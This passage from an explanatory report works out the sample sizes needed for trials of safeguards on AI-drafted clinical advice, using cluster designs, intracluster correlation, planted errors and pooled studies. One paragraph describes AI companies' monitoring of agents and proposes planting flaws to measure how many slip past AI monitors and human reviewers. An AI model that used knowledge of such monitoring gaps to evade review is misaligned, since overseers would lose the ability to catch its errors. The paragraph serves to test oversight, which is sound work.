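Published reporting guidelines cover parts of this sequence. DECIDE-AI is for early clinical studies. According to Fosset and colleagues, it requires researchers to describe how the system fits into daily work, how clinicians interact with it and how it changes during the study. That suits the single hospital, where the team is still adjusting the list. SPIRIT-AI covers the trial protocol, including software versions, updates and human oversight. CONSORT-AI covers the final report, where readers need to learn how each site used the system, which data are missing and what changed during the trial.

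These details would let another hospital judge whether a result applies to its own version and staff. But the guidelines concern reporting, so a trial could follow them and still not measure an escape rate. Fosset and colleagues add that the existing methods for evaluating predictive AI are not enough for LLMs. In this trial, hospitals would have to store the exact draft each physician saw, because running the tool again might not reproduce the error.

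## How large would such an evaluation have to be?

The size of the trial depends mainly on which outcome it measures. A team might have to audit a few thousand records in each arm to show that a new kind of review reduces missed errors, but might have to follow more than 100,000 patients in each arm to show that the review reduces patient harm.

The same formula gives both answers. For a comparison of two proportions, Rutterford, Copas and Eldridge (2015), in *Methods for sample size determination in cluster randomized trials*, give it in a form equivalent to

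*n* = (*z*ₐ + *z*ᵦ)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²,

multiplied by an allowance for grouping that comes in below. Here *n* is the number of records or patients in each arm, *p*₁ is the share with the bad outcome under ordinary review, and *p*₂ is the share expected under the new safeguard.

The two *z* values depend on the error rates chosen for the trial. A two-sided 5% test gives a *z*ₐ of 1.96, which means a 5% chance of finding an effect, in either direction, when the safeguard has none. A power of 80% gives a *z*ᵦ of 0.84, which means an 80% chance of detecting the effect if the safeguard works as well as expected. The square of their sum is 7.85.

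According to *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research* (Naqvi, Divvi and colleagues, 2026), these conventional values imply that a false alarm is about four times as serious as a missed effect. A hospital might reasonably disagree when the missed effect is that a safeguard protects patients. Raising the power to 90% would increase every sample size below by about a third.

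### Harmful advice that reaches the record

In the Kenyan audit, harmful AI advice appeared in the final record in 67 of 1,469 encounters, or 4.6%. If a safeguard would cut this by a third, to 3.0%, the formula gives about 2,500 audited encounters per arm (2,480 with unrounded rates).

The required sample size depends heavily on the assumed benefit, because the formula divides by the square of the difference in rates. If the safeguard cut the rate by only a quarter, each arm would need about 4,600 encounters. Naqvi and colleagues advise planning for the smallest difference that would matter and treating published effects as upper bounds, since small studies are more likely to be published when they overestimate the effect.

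The figure of 2,480 also assumes that the encounters are independent, which they aren't. Some clinicians check advice more carefully than others, so two encounters with the same clinician tend to be more alike than two with different clinicians. The intracluster correlation (ICC) measures this likeness as the share of the variation in the outcome that comes from differences between clinicians. An ICC of 0 means that knowing who the clinician was wouldn't help an auditor predict the outcome, and an ICC of 1 means that each clinician either always or never lets harmful advice through.

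The design effect turns this into a larger sample:

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1) × ICC,

where *m* is the number of encounters per clinician. With 40 encounters each and an ICC of 0.05, it is 2.95. The trial then needs about 7,300 encounters and 183 clinicians per arm. Put another way, 40 encounters with one clinician are worth about as much as 14 encounters with 14 different clinicians.

| ICC | Design effect | Encounters per arm | Clinicians per arm | Spread of clinicians' own rates (standard deviation) |
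|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 2,480 | 62 | None |
| 0.01 | 1.39 | about 3,450 | 87 | 2.1 percentage points |
| 0.05 | 2.95 | about 7,300 | 183 | 4.7 percentage points |
| 0.10 | 4.90 | about 12,150 | 304 | 6.6 percentage points |

No Kenyan figure shows which row is right. The best guide to the ICC for clinicians' decisions comes from a survey of 104,700 encounters with 1,047 Australian family doctors. In *Observed intra-cluster correlation coefficients in a cluster survey sample of patient encounters*, Knox and Chondros (2004) found values from 0.028 for ordering a scan to 0.056 for prescribing any medicine, so 0.05 is a defensible assumption.

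An ICC of 0.05 may be pessimistic. As the last column shows, it would mean that clinicians' own rates typically differ from the 4.6% average by about as much as the average itself, which is possible but a lot of variation for such a rare event. *Impact of an electronic clinical decision support algorithm (eCDSA) on antibiotic prescribing*, a trial in 30 Cambodian health centres, assumed 0.025. The Kenyan trial allowed for a design effect of 1.5 with about 90 patients per officer, which implies an ICC of about 0.006, although its outcome was treatment failure.

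A small pilot could get the ICC badly wrong. In the Australian survey, the ICC for blood-related problems was 0.027, but it fell to 0.011 when Knox and Chondros removed one doctor who dealt with such problems in more than half of encounters. One careless clinician in a pilot of 20 could have a similar effect.

At an ICC of 0.05, the trial would need 366 clinicians in total, compared with 103 in the Kenyan trial, and ten times as many audited encounters as the Kenyan audit. *Key considerations for designing, conducting and analysing a cluster randomized trial* (Hemming and Taljaard, 2023) suggests recruiting 25% more clinicians when they contribute different numbers of records. An audit can largely avoid this increase by sampling the same number of records from each clinician.

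### Planted errors

Planting errors spares auditors from reading the many encounters that contain no harmful advice. In the Kenyan audit, 42% of the harmful advice did not reach the record. If planted errors were caught at that same rate and a safeguard raised it to 60%, the formula gives a required sample of about 117 planted errors per arm, before adjusting for clustering. To find 117 naturally occurring pieces of harmful advice at the Kenyan rate of 7.8%, auditors would need to read about 1,500 encounters.

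Clustering adds little to the required sample size if each clinician sees only a few planted errors. With four errors per clinician and an ICC of 0.05, the design effect is 1.15, and 34 clinicians per arm would be enough. Clinicians may differ more in how well they catch errors than in how often they prescribe, but even an ICC of 0.20 would raise the number only to 47 per arm.

Planting errors reduces the auditing needed, but a longer wait for results offsets some of that saving. If one draft in 100 contains a planted error, each clinician has to review 400 drafts to encounter four. Planting errors more often would shorten the wait, but people tend to look harder when errors are common, so the test would be less like ordinary work.

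Planting errors distorts the result more when natural errors are rare. Evans and colleagues raised the share of mammograms with cancer from about 0.3% to 1%, and no radiologist reported noticing that any case had been inserted. If 7.8% of outputs already contain harmful advice, planting one more in every 100 hardly changes the clinicians' task. But if dangerous errors occur in one draft in 1,000, planting one in 100 makes them 11 times as common. Clinicians in both arms might then catch a larger share of them than they usually would, and the estimated difference between the two kinds of review could be wrong.

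A trial samples errors as well as people. If the team plants the same five mistakes repeatedly, 117 attempts will only show how well clinicians catch those five, so the team needs many different errors.

AI companies need planted problems too, because real ones are rare in their traffic. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) reports that less than 0.01% of AI agents' activity reaches dedicated human safety review. It proposes planting flaws and counting how many get past both the AI monitors and the human reviewers. It also reports that nobody has published a comparable test of the reviewers. Such a test would have to put some flaws directly in the reviewers' queue, because a flaw planted earlier reaches them only if a monitor escalates it.

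### Treatment failure

If a safeguard lowers treatment failure from 2.0%, roughly the rate in the Kenyan trial, to 1.8%, the formula gives about 73,000 patients per arm, or 146,000 in total, before adjusting for clustering. With the trial's design effect of 1.5, the total is about 219,000.

This could be the same safeguard as in the first example. Cutting harmful advice in the record from 4.6% to 3.0% would spare about 15 patients per 1,000. If one in eight of them would otherwise have had a treatment failure, the failure rate would drop by about 0.2 percentage points. Nobody knows the true fraction, but any fraction well below one makes the effect on patients much smaller than the effect on records, and therefore much harder to detect.

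The Kenyan researchers aimed for 9,000 patients, assuming that AI support would halve treatment failure from 2% to 1%. A drop of 0.2 percentage points is a fifth as large, which alone multiplies the required sample by 25. Agweyu and colleagues based their estimate of more than 100,000 patients on simulations run afterwards, and decided with others involved not to extend the trial. They don't give the effect size behind that estimate, so it can't confirm the 146,000 figure, but the two are of the same order of magnitude.

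### When nobody is harmed

A trial of 30,000 cases may also record no serious harm from AI, but the true rate could still be about 1 in 10,000. At that rate, the chance of seeing no harm in 30,000 cases is 0.9999^30,000, or about 5%. In general, after *n* cases with no event, the upper 95% limit on the true rate is about 3/*n* (the rule of three).

At a rate of one in 10,000, 5 million AI-drafted replies a year would include 500 harmful ones. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a guide to drug safety, describes using the rule for side effects that never appeared in a trial. It warns that the rule can make an unseen side effect look more common than it is. The result is an upper limit, and the true rate may be far lower.

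The rule also assumes that the researchers would have noticed any harm. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends checking how thoroughly a study looked for harm before interpreting a count of zero. If a trial detects only half of the injuries, the ceiling after 30,000 cases doubles to 1 in 5,000. The rule doesn't allow for clustering either, so 30,000 safe replies from one version of a model are only weak evidence about the next version.

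### Why more patients cannot replace more sites

Collecting more records from a hospital that has already joined is usually easier than recruiting another one, but it helps only up to a point. The extra records make the estimate for that hospital more precise but provide no information about how other hospitals differ.

*Sample size calculations for cluster randomised controlled trials* (Hemming, Girling and colleagues, 2011) shows that the number of clusters in each arm must be greater than the sample size needed if records were independent, multiplied by the ICC. Otherwise, no number of extra records will give the trial its intended power.

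In the first example, 2,480 multiplied by the ICC of 0.05 is 124, so the trial needs more than 124 clinicians per arm even if each contributes thousands of encounters. The Kenyan trial had about 51 per arm. At that ICC, it could not have reliably detected a one-third cut in harmful advice however long it ran, though it could have detected a cut of about half.

For treatment failure, the ICC implied by the trial's plan is much lower, but the required sample is so large that the minimum is still about 410 officers per arm.

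The same limit applies to a trial that randomises whole hospitals. The table uses the error rates from the first example and assumes an ICC of 0.01 between records from the same hospital.

| Audited records per hospital | Hospitals per arm | Audited records per arm |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 74 | 3,700 |
| 200 | 38 | 7,600 |
| 1,000 | 28 | 28,000 |
| 5,000 | 26 | 130,000 |

A sensible trial would probably audit about 200 records per hospital. Increasing the number from 50 to 200 reduces the hospitals needed per arm by 36 and requires about 3,900 more audits, while increasing it from 1,000 to 5,000 reduces them by only two and requires more than 100,000 additional audits.

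Hemming, Girling and colleagues met this limit while planning a trial of support workers who encouraged breastfeeding. The region had only 40 midwifery teams, 20 per arm, and the goal was to raise the breastfeeding rate from 40% to 50%. With an ICC of 0.005, 22 women per team would have been enough to detect that increase. With an ICC of 0.07, which was also plausible, the trial could not have detected an increase smaller than about 12 percentage points, however many women each team included.

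Hemming and Taljaard put the theoretical minimum at eight clusters, four per arm. Six clusters can be split equally between two arms in only 20 ways, so even the most extreme result has a 10% chance of arising by luck in either direction. They also recommend a statistical correction for trials with fewer than about 40 clusters. Measuring errors at every hospital before the trial starts, as the design in the previous section does, can reduce the number of hospitals needed, because each hospital's earlier error rate explains part of the difference between hospitals.

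### Pooling several studies

Few organisations could recruit 76 hospitals or 366 clinicians. Five health systems, each with 37 clinicians per arm, would together have enough clinicians for the first example, provided the safeguard worked about equally well in all five.

Researchers in other fields have planned for this from the start. *NeOProM* combined five trials of oxygen levels for premature babies. Ruling out a 4-percentage-point increase in death or serious disability required more than 5,000 infants, but the largest trial had a recruitment target of 1,310.

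The teams have to agree on their measures before they have results. *Quantifying the advantages of conducting a prospective meta-analysis (PMA)* (Seidler, Hunter and colleagues, 2021) examined four trials on preventing obesity in young children whose teams joined forces after planning their studies separately. For the main outcome, the trials had power of 0.16 to 0.35 individually and 0.83 together. The share of outcome categories that all four measured rose from 18% to 91%. But only 7% of the exact questions and measures were the same in all four, and 59% appeared in just one.

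For safeguards, that second kind of disagreement would do the most damage. The health systems would need a common definition and severity scale for errors, and a shared set of test records to check that their auditors apply both the same way. Each would also have to report its raw error counts and its ICC, so that the next team doesn't have to guess the ICC.

Research on clinical language models is far from this. *Fine-Tuning, Retrieval-Augmented Generation, and Hybrid Adaptation of Language Models for Clinical Decision-Making*, a September 2026 review, could not pool its studies because their outcomes and designs differed too much. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, did pool some results, but had only three studies that measured time. They call for multicentre trials with shared core outcomes that prioritise safety and errors.

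Pooling also helps less when the true effect varies from place to place, because the analysis has to estimate that variation too. *Power analysis for random‐effects meta‐analysis* (Jackson and Turner, 2017) examined 1,991 published meta-analyses and found that a pooled analysis that allows for such variation usually needs at least five studies to be reliably more powerful than the individual studies in it. Two or three hospitals that pool their results may therefore gain little, especially if their staff use the same safeguard in different ways.
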